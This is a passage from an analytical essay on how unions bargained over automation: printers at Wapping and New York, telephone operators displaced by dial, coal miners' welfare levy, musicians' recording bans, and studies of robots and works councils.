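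The published totals don't separate these members from those whose jobs had disappeared. The fall from 120,000 to 45,000 is therefore a better measure of the union's decline than of the number of printing jobs lost, and the halving after 1984 shouldn't be attributed to computers alone.

### Printers who refused a deal

In 1964 printers struck three Toronto dailies. Newspaper Guild members crossed the printers' picket lines, and the strike failed. The ITU lost another strike at the Chicago Tribune in the mid-1980s.

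The most famous defeat came in Britain. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, moved its four national newspapers from Fleet Street to a new plant at Wapping in east London. The print unions had held off computer typesetting on Fleet Street for years. They rejected the company's terms for the new plant, which included a ban on strikes, and about 5,500 workers walked out. The company dismissed them all. Members of the electricians' union helped run the plant, and trucks kept carrying the papers past the pickets. After just over a year the unions gave up. The strikers could claim severance money, but they didn't get their jobs back.

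Wapping is not a clean test of refusing a deal, because British law had recently become much harder on picketing and the company had prepared the plant in secret. Resistance had also kept Fleet Street's printers in well-paid work for over a decade after the New York contract. But when it failed, they lost their jobs all at once, whereas New York's printers left over decades. The strikers had little left to bargain with by 1986 because the company had a plant that could run without them, as the News had in 1974.

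### Did the union cause its own decline?

Zagorsky attributes publishers' eagerness to buy typesetting computers partly to high pay and long strikes. Freeman's account gives this some support, since publishers in other cities brought in new equipment after the war to get around the union's control of the work. But in New York, union militancy delayed the machines. The Los Angeles Times, which kept unions out, was quick to install computers in the early 1960s, while the New York Post had to give one up in 1965 and the Daily News and the New York Times waited until 1974. Strikes may still have encouraged manufacturers to develop the equipment, which comparing cities would not show. Publishers also had a reason to automate regardless of printers' pay, because they could save money by not having every story typed twice.

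Bolshevik Tendency argues that the guarantees ensured only that membership would keep falling. Sherman likewise says the 1974 deal stopped Local 6 from bringing in younger printers. They are right that a group with no new hires eventually disappears. But in 1992 the News employed 167 guaranteed printers and had work for between 40 and 108. The guarantee was keeping membership above what the work could support, and a contract that required new hiring would have had to create jobs with no work to do.

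Kerth believes the union's leaders adapted as far as they could, until desktop publishing left composing rooms with no work at all. Desktop publishing best explains the loss of members, since typesetting also disappeared from commercial print shops that had no part in the 1974 contracts. It doesn't explain the loss of leverage, which came earlier. In May 1974, the printers could no longer stop the Daily News from publishing, when hundreds of them still worked there and none yet had the new guarantee.

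The union might have done better by following the work. Much of the printers' typing passed to reporters and advertising staff, many of whom the Newspaper Guild represented. In *As the Ink Fades*, an interview by the design scholar Dakota Brown, the former shop steward Michael Neuschatz blames the ITU's slowness to adapt. In 1965 the two unions were paying lip service to a merger, but many Guild officers feared that the much larger ITU would swallow theirs. Both eventually joined the Communications Workers, and by 2003 the few former printers still at the Washington Post belonged to the Guild. An earlier merger would have kept more members in one union, but it might not have restored the power to stop a paper, since the Post had kept publishing without its reporters in 1974.

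## Telephone operators: strikes against an automatic exchange

In April 1919 telephone operators across New England walked out, and the region had almost no telephone service for most of a week. When telephone workers struck nationwide in 1947, more than three-quarters of local service kept running on the first day. Between those strikes AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, had converted over half of them to dial. The operators replaced by dial between the wars appear to have received nothing in return.

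### Connecting a call by hand

When a caller picked up the telephone, a light came on at the local exchange, and an "A" operator asked for the number. She sometimes connected the call herself, but usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other party. At busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000, as Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). A operators also timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing.

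By the early 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and about half its workers were operators. It recruited young, white, American-born women, and as many as 40 percent of its operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that nearly 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

In an automatic exchange, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches until the call reached the right line. A telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dial, but the change itself, called a cutover, took a few minutes. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and requests for information. AT&T's engineers expected dial to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

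### Why the last cutover came in 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

AT&T waited until 1919 to begin automating its exchanges partly because early automatic equipment was no cheaper or better than operators. But AT&T had also built the rest of its business around operators. For example, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers to let them dial the start of the name. It also had to find new ways to bill calls and help confused callers, and to build equipment that linked manual and automatic exchanges. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model of such a firm, automating the central task alone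 doesn't pay if the mismatch with the rest of the business costs more than the machine saves.

The sixty years after 1919 had more to do with the size of towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that running costs rise in proportion to possible connections. If each costs c with operators and c′ with dial, then in a network of any size dial saves about

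(c − c′)Q²/2

Dial is worth installing when that saving exceeds its fixed cost, F. The smallest network worth converting therefore has about

Q = √(2F/(c − c′))

subscribers. A town with a tenth of a city's subscribers saves only a hundredth as much. Even a big improvement in the equipment brings in few new towns, since halving F lowers the minimum size by only 29 percent.

The assumption is crude, because people in a big city don't call everyone else in it, but it fits the order in which places got dial service. By 1940, at least some dial service had reached 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of smaller places. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas.

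AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly might also have slowed its automation. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have weakened its interest in saving labor. But AT&T used spending on dial equipment to justify higher telephone rates, so regulation may have encouraged automation. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how fast competing companies would have automated.

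### The operators who lost their jobs

To find out when each city switched, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages and combined the results with an internal AT&T list. They identified 688 cities that switched before the 1940 census. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole town usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city switched.

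Following individual women was harder because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. They could trace only about 17 percent of the operators, so they weighted the sample to make it more representative.

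Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. The effect was largest for women who were over 25 at the start. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

Among women of all ages who still had jobs, those from cities with dial worked in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not ask about individual wages until 1940, so these figures use typical pay in each occupation and leave out any pay cuts within an occupation.

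A Labor Department report from 1933, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had jobs in other industries. That leaves 27, about a third, in neither group. Many of the other 51 had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

### The young women who never became operators

Women who reached working age after a cutover fared much better. The share of all young, white, American-born women who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

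The jobs young women took instead are better evidence that they found work. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Women aged 16 to 20 moved mainly into restaurant work, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor's office might hire a stenographer to take patient notes.

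Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer wanted. They found no clear drop in young women's wages, though they couldn't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The recovery also depended on the local economy, as young women's employment did fall after a cutover in places where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe.

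The two groups fared differently largely because the older operators had more to lose. A 17-year-old looking for a first job in 1930 could train as a typist as easily as an operator. A 35-year-old operator had spent years learning skills that were useful to one company, in one of the few jobs that offered women a career. Hotels, hospitals and large firms employed some operators on their own switchboards, but they hired very few of the displaced women. Any payment for automation would have mattered most to these older operators, who needed a union to bargain for it.

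### New England in 1919 and 1923

The federal government took control of the telephones during the First World War, and afterwards the postmaster general refused to negotiate with the operators or let the company negotiate with them. On April 15, 1919, about 8,000 operators went on strike in every New England state except Connecticut. According to Hunter's *The Telephone Strike* (1919), there was no telephone service for six days except a small emergency service for police and fire.

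Strikebreakers could not keep the system working, and Boston's police refused to help break the strike, as Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike* recounts. The government gave way, and the company and the operators reached an agreement within two days. The operators won a change to the "split trick", a working day divided by an unpaid three-hour break. They also won a raise of $3 to $4 a week and the right to bargain collectively, according to their union's magazine, The Electrical Worker (2025).

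Four years later they struck again and lost. Simons (1923), in *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine*, a report for a Communist newspaper, lists their demands as a seven-hour day and $5 more a week, when the top of the pay scale was $22. Service was "practically at a standstill" in Worcester, Springfield, Lawrence and other cities outside Boston. In Boston many operators stayed at work because the strike's leader, Julia O'Connor, had recently revoked their local union's charter.

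The company brought in replacements by taxi and refused arbitration. Boston's labor federation had promised to raise $50,000 for the strikers, but the city's unions had delivered only about $3,000. After about four weeks the strikers offered to drop their demands if they could all have their jobs back. The company refused, because it wanted to keep the replacements.

The historian Stephen Norwood treats the 1923 strike as a fight over dial service, according to *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* (2007), a review of four histories. The union argued that subscribers could not dial their own numbers, and it proposed shorter hours to limit unemployment if dial came anyway. This fits Simons's account if the union wanted the seven-hour day partly to save jobs. Simons also suggests that the company wanted to get rid of the union before workers could ask for "a sum to tide them over" while they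 learned another trade. Simons was guessing at the company's motives, and doesn't report that the strikers had asked for such a payment.

The company defeated the 1923 strike with replacement workers, not automatic exchanges. The union was divided and had little money, and no federal law required the company to bargain. Lawrence didn't get dial until December 1924, and Worcester didn't get it until 1930. By the time dial spread through most American cities, the operators had already lost the organization that could have demanded concessions in return for accepting it.

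### Whether the strikes brought in dial

Mass Moments claims that the 1919 strike persuaded the company to depend less on operators, and Norwood says AT&T adopted dial partly to break the union. But AT&T's engineers began recommending dial for large cities in 1917. The Norfolk exchange opened seven months after the strike, and an exchange usually took much longer than that to prepare.

Unions may still have affected where dial went first. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial by 1940, a large difference given that only 13 percent of all the cities had it by then. But a city's population explained nearly ten times as much of the variation as any other factor, and among cities that got dial by 1940, unionized ones did not get it significantly earlier. Lawrence and Lowell are ten miles apart and both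 had union operators before the 1919 strike, yet Lowell got dial more than 14 years after Lawrence. Strikes may have influenced some local managers, but AT&T had enough reason to automate even without strikes.

### A national strike with dial telephones

After 1923 AT&T set up company unions, employee associations that it controlled. The National Labor Relations Act outlawed these in 1935, so they became formally independent and later joined in a loose National Federation of Telephone Workers, in which each union could still sign its own contract. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* summarizes John Schacht's history, which shows that AT&T planned its bargaining nationally and played the local unions off against one another.

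The federation called a national strike on April 7, 1947. About 287,000 of its members took part, along with 53,000 workers from other unions, according to a photo caption in the Los Angeles Evening Herald and Express (1947). On the first day the strike stopped 80 percent of long-distance calls but less than a quarter of local service. Prairie Public (2022) gives the federation's membership as 630,000, but that looks more like the size of the whole industry's workforce.

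Dial explains most of the difference between the strike's effects on local and long-distance service. About 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dial in 1940, and a wartime copper shortage then stopped nearly all installation. If the share was similar in 1947, a complete walkout by operators could have stopped about 40 percent of local service. Less than 25 percent actually stopped, so supervisors or operators who stayed at work must have kept some manual exchanges going.

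In the bargaining formula, local strike output had risen from almost zero in 1919 to more than 0.75. Long-distance strike output was about 0.2 on the first day. By early May, long-distance service had recovered to 40 percent of normal, and automatic telephones had worked "almost perfectly throughout", according to the Grey River Argus' *U.S. Phone Strikes Settled After Three Weeks' Stoppage* (1947).

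The federation's member unions settled separately. *Phone Strike Ends in City* (Statesville Record Landmark, 1947) reported that Southern Bell workers got $2 to $4 more a week after 33 days on strike. Prices were about 30 percent higher than in 1919, so these workers gained less in real terms from a month on strike than New England's operators had from less than a week. The comparison is rough because the regions and economic conditions differed, but it fits the prediction that strikers win less when the machines keep running.

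Some unionists blamed the federation's loose structure for its weakness. In 1947 they replaced it with a more centralized union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which joined the Congress of Industrial Organizations in 1949. Centralizing did not solve the problem of dial service. The CWA's strike in April 1952 barely affected New England. Only 300 of the region's 18,000 operators were CWA members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Unaffected by Telephone Strikes*, and the rest belonged to a union that was not on strike. Boston's operators could also dial most long-distance numbers directly, no longer needing an operator at the other end, so a strike in another city stopped fewer calls to and from Boston.

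New England had more than twice as many operators in 1952 as had struck in 1919, but they had less power to stop telephone service.

### Why AT&T could automate without a buyout

Operators left their jobs far faster than newspaper printers did, which let AT&T shed operators without paying them to leave. If 40 percent leave each year and nobody replaces them, 36 percent remain after two years and 22 percent after three. A company that stopped hiring permanent operators when it began preparing for dial, and filled the gaps with temporary workers, could lose most of the people it no longer needed by the day of the cutover.

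Attrition could not remove the women who wanted a career, but there were not many of them. In 1920 fewer than a third of operators were over 25, so severance pay for that group would have cost much less than a guarantee for the whole workforce. AT&T's operating companies sometimes asked local businesses to find work for displaced operators, but this help was voluntary, and the women had no contract to enforce if it failed.

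The CWA later tried to get compensation or other jobs for workers displaced by technology. The historian Venus Green regards these efforts as an exception to the union's general acceptance of new technology. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* notes that the efforts were limited and left management free to choose its machines.

By the early 1980s the union's contracts with AT&T included severance pay based on length of service, income payments for some surplus workers who left early, and temporary pay protection for workers who had to move to lower-paid jobs. The 1980 contract set up joint technology committees and required the company to give six months' notice of major changes. In 1986 AT&T and its unions created a jointly run retraining program. These terms helped workers leave or change jobs, but they gave the union no veto over equipment and no levy on the calls that machines handled.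 They came more than half a century after Norfolk's cutover, too late to help the first women displaced by dial service.

### How the union outlived the switchboard

Dial did not reduce the total number of operators at first. Feigenbaum and Gross counted them in the census:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
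| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| Young white women as a share of telephone-industry operators | 72% | 68% | 59% | 28% |

Growing demand for telephone service created operator jobs in places without dial, while cutovers to dial eliminated them elsewhere. The remaining work was more complex, and the companies gave more of it to experienced women. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, puts the peak at more than 350,000 AT&T operators in the late 1940s. That would be more than double the 1940 count for the whole telephone industry, so the figure may include operators at other employers' switchboards. The occupation has since almost disappeared, with about 4,000 operators left in recent years, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Remember When, Chattanooga?*.

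The CWA survived because it never depended on operators alone. It organized everyone in the telephone industry, including the technicians and clerks whose numbers grew after a cutover. The printers joined through the merger of 1986, followed by reporters, flight attendants and factory workers. By the 2010s the union said it represented about 700,000 people, more than twice as many as had struck with its predecessor in 1947. Some of its members work in call centers, where companies are now introducing AI.

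The union's survival did little for many operators. The technicians who maintained automatic exchanges were nearly all men, and displaced operators were only about 1 percentage point more likely than their peers to end up in another telephone job. AT&T hired no Black operators until the 1940s. According to Green, it began recruiting them in large numbers only in the late 1960s, when it could not find enough white workers for low-paid jobs with little future. Schacht acknowledges that skilled workers tended to dominate the union and that it sometimes neglected operators' interests. Because of this discrimination, the operators' losses can't be blamed only on dial service or the lack of a good automation contract. With access to the technicians' jobs, women could have moved into maintenance, as some Pacific longshoremen did by becoming mechanics.

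Representing technicians also did not restore the strike threat of 1919, because an automatic exchange can run for some time without technicians while repairs and new installations pile up. New York Telephone's technicians struck in July 1971 for seven months, one of only two major strikes that the U.S. Department of Labor listed as continuing into 1972. In August 1983, well over half a million telephone workers struck AT&T for about three weeks. They won raises and money for retraining, but most customers could still dial their own calls throughout the strike.

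## Coal miners, musicians and statistical studies: a test of the pattern

Both dock unions kept their leverage after they accepted machines, while the newspaper printers and telephone operators lost theirs. One explanation that fits all four cases is that employers still could not load or unload ships during a strike, but they could print newspapers and connect calls. However, this explanation comes from the same cases it explains. Writers also tend to pick cases that ended dramatically, so they are likely to miss a union that gave up a crew rule in 1955 and carried on much as before, without a famous strike.

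Coal mining and recorded music offer a fairer test, because the explanation makes a definite prediction about each. It predicts that the miners' union kept its leverage, since mining machines are useless without miners to run them, and that musicians ended up like the printers, since a record plays with no musician in the room. Both predictions are partly wrong.

### The coal bargain of 1950

In February 1950 about 370,000 members of the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) were on strike, and by March 3 President Truman had told Congress that coal stocks were almost exhausted. The settlement raised pay by 70 cents a day and increased the levy for the union's welfare fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal. Ten months later, after secret talks, the large operators granted another $1.60 a day without a strike.

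David, in the West Virginia Encyclopedia, writes that the union and the coal operators negotiated the 1950 contract and later ones on the understanding that the union would not resist mechanization and would share in the proceeds. Price (2008), in *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, found no mention of this understanding in the contract as the union's journal printed it in 1951. The only changes were the raise and the dates. John L. Lewis, the union's president, didn't mention machines in his letter to members either, and a policy committee usually approved wage contracts. Most miners probably didn't know they had an automation deal, while longshoremen and New York printers voted on theirs.

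Oil was taking coal's customers, and Lewis was open about his general view that a smaller, mechanized industry could pay its workers better. Price quotes his biographers as saying he preferred an industry with 200,000 well-paid miners to one with 500,000 destitute ones.

He got almost exactly that number within ten years. The employment figures below come from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the federal mine safety agency (MSHA), and the output figures come from the National Mining Association's *Historic Bituminous Coal Production* (2016).

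| | 1950 | 1960 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal miners | 483,239 | 189,679 | 133,302 |
| Bituminous (soft) coal, million tons | 516 | 416 | 561 |
| Tons per miner | 1,070 | 2,190 | 4,200 |

The count of miners includes those who dug anthracite, or hard coal, so the figures for tons per miner are slightly too low, probably more so in 1950. The trend is still clear. Output fell by a fifth in the 1950s, which would have eliminated about 95,000 jobs if nothing else had changed. The other 200,000 or so disappeared because each remaining miner produced twice as much.

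Some of those 200,000 jobs had been part-time in practice. Price cites a 1950 estimate that 300,000 men working 200 days a year could dig all the coal the country was expected to need. The mines employed 400,000 at the time. As on the New York docks, part of the fall in headcount therefore meant steadier work for those who stayed.

The miners had neither a job guarantee nor a promise that operators would cut jobs only by attrition. Such a promise might have been less expensive than it sounds. The mining workforce shrank by an average of 9 percent a year in the 1950s, close to the rate of 7 to 9 percent a year at which New York's printers, whose jobs were guaranteed, left without layoffs. But the mining losses came in bursts. The number of miners fell by 19 percent in 1954 alone, and few operators could have kept that many people on the payroll until they retired.

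Nearly 60 percent of West Virginia's coal miners lost their jobs between 1950 and 1960. Price says Lewis expected a more gradual decline that the region could absorb.

Miners who kept their jobs did very well at first. In January 1952 they earned an average of $86.99 a week, more than any other major group of American industrial workers. By the early 1970s, however, they earned less than auto and steel workers, and the gap was widening.

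### A levy that non-union mines didn't pay

Lewis first won the welfare levy in 1946 from the federal government, which had seized the mines during a strike. The levy began at 5 cents a ton and reached 40 cents in 1952. Barbara Berney, a former analyst at the fund, wrote in Southern Exposure in 1978 that by the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation for 97,000 disabled miners, some of whom had spent years in bed without seeing a doctor. It also built ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

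The contract fixed the levy but not the benefits. Trustees set those and could change them at any time, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) recounts. Whenever income fell short, the beneficiaries bore the loss:

- In 1954 the fund stopped benefits for some 30,000 disabled miners and 24,000 widows and children, according to Woodrum and Rothman (1991), in *Proposals for Funding United Mine Workers of America Retiree Health Benefits*.
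- In 1960 it withdrew health cards in a single day from 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year.
- In 1962 it put the hospitals up for sale. A Presbyterian church board bought them for $8 million, mostly with federal money.

Workers who lost their jobs to the machines were thus among the first to lose the benefits the machines were supposed to fund.

The fund's income depended on how much coal came from union mines. Coal Age, a trade magazine, reported that the union's share of soft coal had fallen from nearly 90 percent at its peak in the 1930s and 1940s to between 70 and 75 percent in 1965. National output was almost the same in 1965 as in 1950. If the union still had that peak share in 1950, its mines were producing 80 million to 105 million fewer tons a year by 1965. At 40 cents a ton, that coal would have brought the fund $32 million to $42 million a year.

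Coal Age blamed the levy for part of this decline. It reported that in 1950 and 1951 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, was signing coal contracts at $2.45 to $4.70 a ton. A 40-cent levy was 9 to 16 percent of those prices. A non-union mine could undercut its competitors by that much, or give the money to its workers. Berney writes that by 1974 many non-union companies were raising wages by the amount of the levy, which gave their miners a reason not to join the union.

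The shipping lines that pay container royalties can't avoid them that way at the large Atlantic ports, where the same union works all the ships. A levy lasts only if the employers who owe it can't lose much business to employers who don't.

The owners of one small company alleged that the union and the large operators had conspired to impose the 1950 terms on every mine, whether or not it could afford them, in order to drive out small producers. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether this had happened. But it held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. A union may still seek the same terms from every employer, as long as it acts on its own.

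### Higher promises and fewer companies to pay for them

In 1974 coal operators promised retired miners a health card for life. Money ran short within three years, and the trustees made members pay part of their medical bills. About 90,000 miners went on strike for ten weeks in protest.

The 1978 contract changed who bore the risk. After a 111-day strike, the operators won the right to insure their own workers and retirees, which ended the common health plan for most of them. The old plans continued for earlier retirees and for those whose employers had closed, and the companies that signed the contract had to guarantee the benefits. This protected retirees better than a fixed levy did, but it gave companies a stronger reason to leave.

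Suppose 60 companies share a plan's cost of $60 million equally, at $1 million each. If 20 close or continue with non-union workers, the other 40 must pay $1.5 million each, and more of them will want to leave. According to the Supreme Court, a spiral of this kind occurred in the 1980s. By 1990 the plans had a deficit of about $110 million.

The 1988 contract also ended the per-ton levy and based contributions entirely on hours worked. The per-ton levy had applied to coal produced by machines, but under the hourly levy an operator that mechanized further would owe less because it used less labor.

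In 1992, more than 100,000 people faced reduced health coverage or none, federal auditors at the GAO later reported. Congress passed a law that year requiring companies that had employed the retirees to pay for their coverage. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that the law could not be applied to one former coal operator, Eastern Enterprises.

The miners' union kept its jurisdiction over the new machines at union mines, and those mines still stopped when members struck. The prediction failed because customers could buy coal from nonunion mines. For a whole industry, strike output includes whatever employers outside the union can supply, which in coal was about 10 percent of normal output in the union's best years and at least 25 percent by 1965.

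Employment did not decide how well the union fared. The union lost its common health plan in 1978, even though the number of miners had nearly doubled since 1969. The count rose partly because it began to include office workers in 1973, but mainly because the mines were hiring again.

### Musicians strike against the record

Musicians made the records that replaced them, whereas engineers made cranes and typesetting computers. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), said that in no other trade "does the workman create the machine which destroys him". A radio station could buy a record once and play it for years in place of a live band. A court decision in 1940 confirmed the stations' right to do this, according to *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), written by a lawyer for the musicians' New York local.

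On August 1, 1942, Petrillo ordered AFM members to stop making records. The record companies had expected the ban. DownBeat (2024) describes marathon sessions in May, June and July to build up a stock of unreleased recordings, and the companies could also reissue old ones. They could therefore keep selling records during the strike for as long as the public would buy this material.

The stock of recordings gradually lost its value. University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* notes that Decca and Capitol, then smaller labels, had settled by 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944, by which time they were losing sales to companies with new music. Petrillo had ignored a back-to-work order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt. In 1942, more than 70 percent of the public had wanted the ban to end.

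The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and 5 cents per record, according to Stereophile. This is the closest precedent for a fee on works that replace the people who made them. A fee on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy any identifiable person, would rest on a similar idea.

The musicians did better than predicted because they struck against the record companies rather than the radio stations that were replacing them. The stations could keep playing old records indefinitely, so the ban hardly affected them, but the record companies needed union musicians to record new songs. A union in this position can charge for replacement only while someone still wants its members' new work, because otherwise it has nothing to withhold.

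### The money went to other musicians

Petrillo put the levy into a union fund instead of sending it to the people who had played on the records. The fund hired musicians for free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals, and made some payments to unemployed members. By Mars's figures, it collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians, or roughly $100 each.

There was a good argument for this. The musicians who played on a record had been paid for the session, while the dance band that lost its job to the record had received nothing. A levy shared only among recording musicians would have gone to the people who had already gained from the new technology.

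Congress disliked the union's control of so much money. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 banned employers from paying a union for services nobody performed, which made the fund illegal. After a second recording ban, which lasted most of 1948, the companies agreed to pay into a new fund run jointly with the union. It still exists as the Music Performance Trust Fund.

In the 1950s Petrillo began diverting recording musicians' own pay into this fund. Their 10 percent raise in 1954, the first in eight years, went entirely to the fund, according to *For the Record* (Burlingame 1997). In 1955 the union also took the $25 that each musician had received when a studio sold a film to television.

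The worst mistake was a levy on television. From 1951, a producer who wanted union musicians to record the music for a show had to pay the fund 5 percent of the show's whole budget, and pay again for each rerun. On a $50,000 budget, the levy was $2,500 before the producer hired anyone, enough to pay 60 musicians for a session at the union's rate for making records, $41.25. By 1955, four-fifths of filmed television shows used music recorded in Europe or Mexico instead.

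A levy set too high stops an employer from using a new technology only if the employer has no other way to get it. In 1965, New York's printers demanded half the savings from a computer, and the Post gave up the computer. When musicians demanded too much from television, producers kept using recordings but stopped hiring the musicians.

Recording musicians in Los Angeles sued the union and formed a rival, the Musicians Guild of America. Berliner (2016) recalls in *Another Take on James Petrillo* that the guild won the right to bargain for television musicians in July 1958. The guild dropped the 5 percent charge and got a promise of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. The dispute ended in 1961, when the AFM agreed to give half the record levy to the musicians who had made the records and to let members vote on their contracts. The rebels then rejoined the AFM.

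Berliner was an officer of the recording musicians' association that published Burlingame's book, and both writers are mostly critical of Petrillo. Mars thinks musicians owe him a huge debt. But all three agree that the levy went mainly to people who had not made the records.

### Did live work come back?

The fund was too small to bring back the jobs lost to records. A 1956 magazine article, which both Burlingame and Berliner cite, reported that the fund paid $2,080,000 to 179,000 people in one year, an average of $11.60 each. That was a little over a quarter of the pay for one recording session. Many recipients were dentists, merchants and machinists who played only occasionally.

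Petrillo believed that records had eliminated up to 60 percent of live music jobs. That figure was part of a campaign and is hard to check, but even a much smaller loss would have far exceeded the fund.

The levy has nevertheless lasted. Record companies including Sony and Universal still support the fund, which has distributed more than $630 million since 1948, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2025). That averages about $8 million a year across the United States and Canada. The fund expects stable payments and a steady number of concerts, according to its *MPTF Annual Report 2024 25* (2025).

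Weissman (2019) reports in *The Viability of the American Federation of Musicians in the 21st Century* that the union's membership has fallen by more than 75 percent since the 1980s. Membership is a poor guide to musicians' employment because so many members earned their living at something else. But the decline does show that a levy can continue after the union that won it has lost most of its members.

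### What larger samples can add

Statistical studies cover far more workplaces than these histories, though most concern factory robots. Their findings conflict on whether worker representation slows automation.

*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) compared more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots than otherwise similar workplaces without them. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) used a 2016 survey of German employers to study works councils, which are elected by employees and have legal rights to information, consultation and some joint decisions. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, but where much of the work was physically demanding, councils were associated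 with more of it.

Workers may resist or welcome a machine depending on what it does to their own jobs, which would reconcile the two studies. A robot that lifts car doors, for example, spares people's backs. But both studies make comparisons at a single point in time, and an employer that manages change well may have both a cooperative council and many robots.

The evidence on incumbent workers is better. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) followed German workers and local labor markets from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, by about two jobs per robot in an early version of the study, but did not raise incumbents' risk of losing their jobs. Many moved to different work at the same company. Manufacturing employment fell entirely because employers hired fewer young people, and growth in service jobs offset the loss.

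This closely resembles what happened on the Pacific docks and in the New York composing rooms, but across a whole country rather than within a single union. Germany's unions and works councils are a plausible reason, but the study mainly compares places by how many robots they have, not by whether they have unions. American telephone operators had no such protection, and Feigenbaum and Gross found the opposite pattern among them, with incumbents losing the most and young women finding other work.

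Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of the United States from 1980 to 2016 attributes to automation 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers who differ in characteristics such as education, age and sex. About a fifth of that effect, or a tenth of the total growth in inequality, came from automating jobs that had paid more than similar workers could earn elsewhere. That share covers all such jobs, not just unionized ones, and the studies by Arnoud and Byambasuren give mixed evidence on what unions add.

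None of these studies measures whether a union could win its next contract after the machines arrived. Governments count robots, workers and wages every year, but nobody keeps a national record of union leverage, so the individual histories are still the best evidence for that outcome.

### The cases side by side

The table below uses the same three outcomes for each group. "Strike output" includes supplies from outside the struck employers.

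| | Pacific docks | Atlantic docks | New York printers | Telephone operators | Coal miners | Recording musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Buyout fund, pensions, guarantees | Income guarantee, levy, later limits on machines | Lifetime job guarantee | None between the wars | Raises and a levy | Levy |
| Demand | Grew strongly | Moved away from New York, grew in the South | Fell as papers closed | Grew | Fell in the 1950s, then recovered | Grew |
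| Strike output | Low | Low | Almost none in 1962, near normal at the News in 1974 | Local calls: near zero in 1919, over 75% in 1947 | About 10%, rising to at least 25% by 1965 | High at first, then falling as stocks aged |
| Control of hiring | Strong, through joint hiring halls | Partial | Strong until 1974 | None | Little | Companies chose players but needed union members |
| Jurisdiction over new work | Cranes, later maintenance | Cranes, but lost much container packing | Lost typing to reporters and advertising staff | Maintenance went to male technicians | Kept at union mines | Kept new recordings, not replays |
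| Non-union competition | Little on the coast | Container packing inland | Other staff could do the work | Replacements in 1923 | Strong and growing | Foreign recordings |
| Incumbents' pay and security | Rose a great deal | Rose | Mostly protected | Displaced women lost | High pay for those who stayed, no job security | Recording players lost raises to the fund |
| Members | Down 10% in the 1960s, later recovered | New York workforce down 35% in the 1960s | Guaranteed group disappeared | Union broken in 1923, a broader one grew later | Miners down 61% in the 1950s | Down over 75% since the 1980s |
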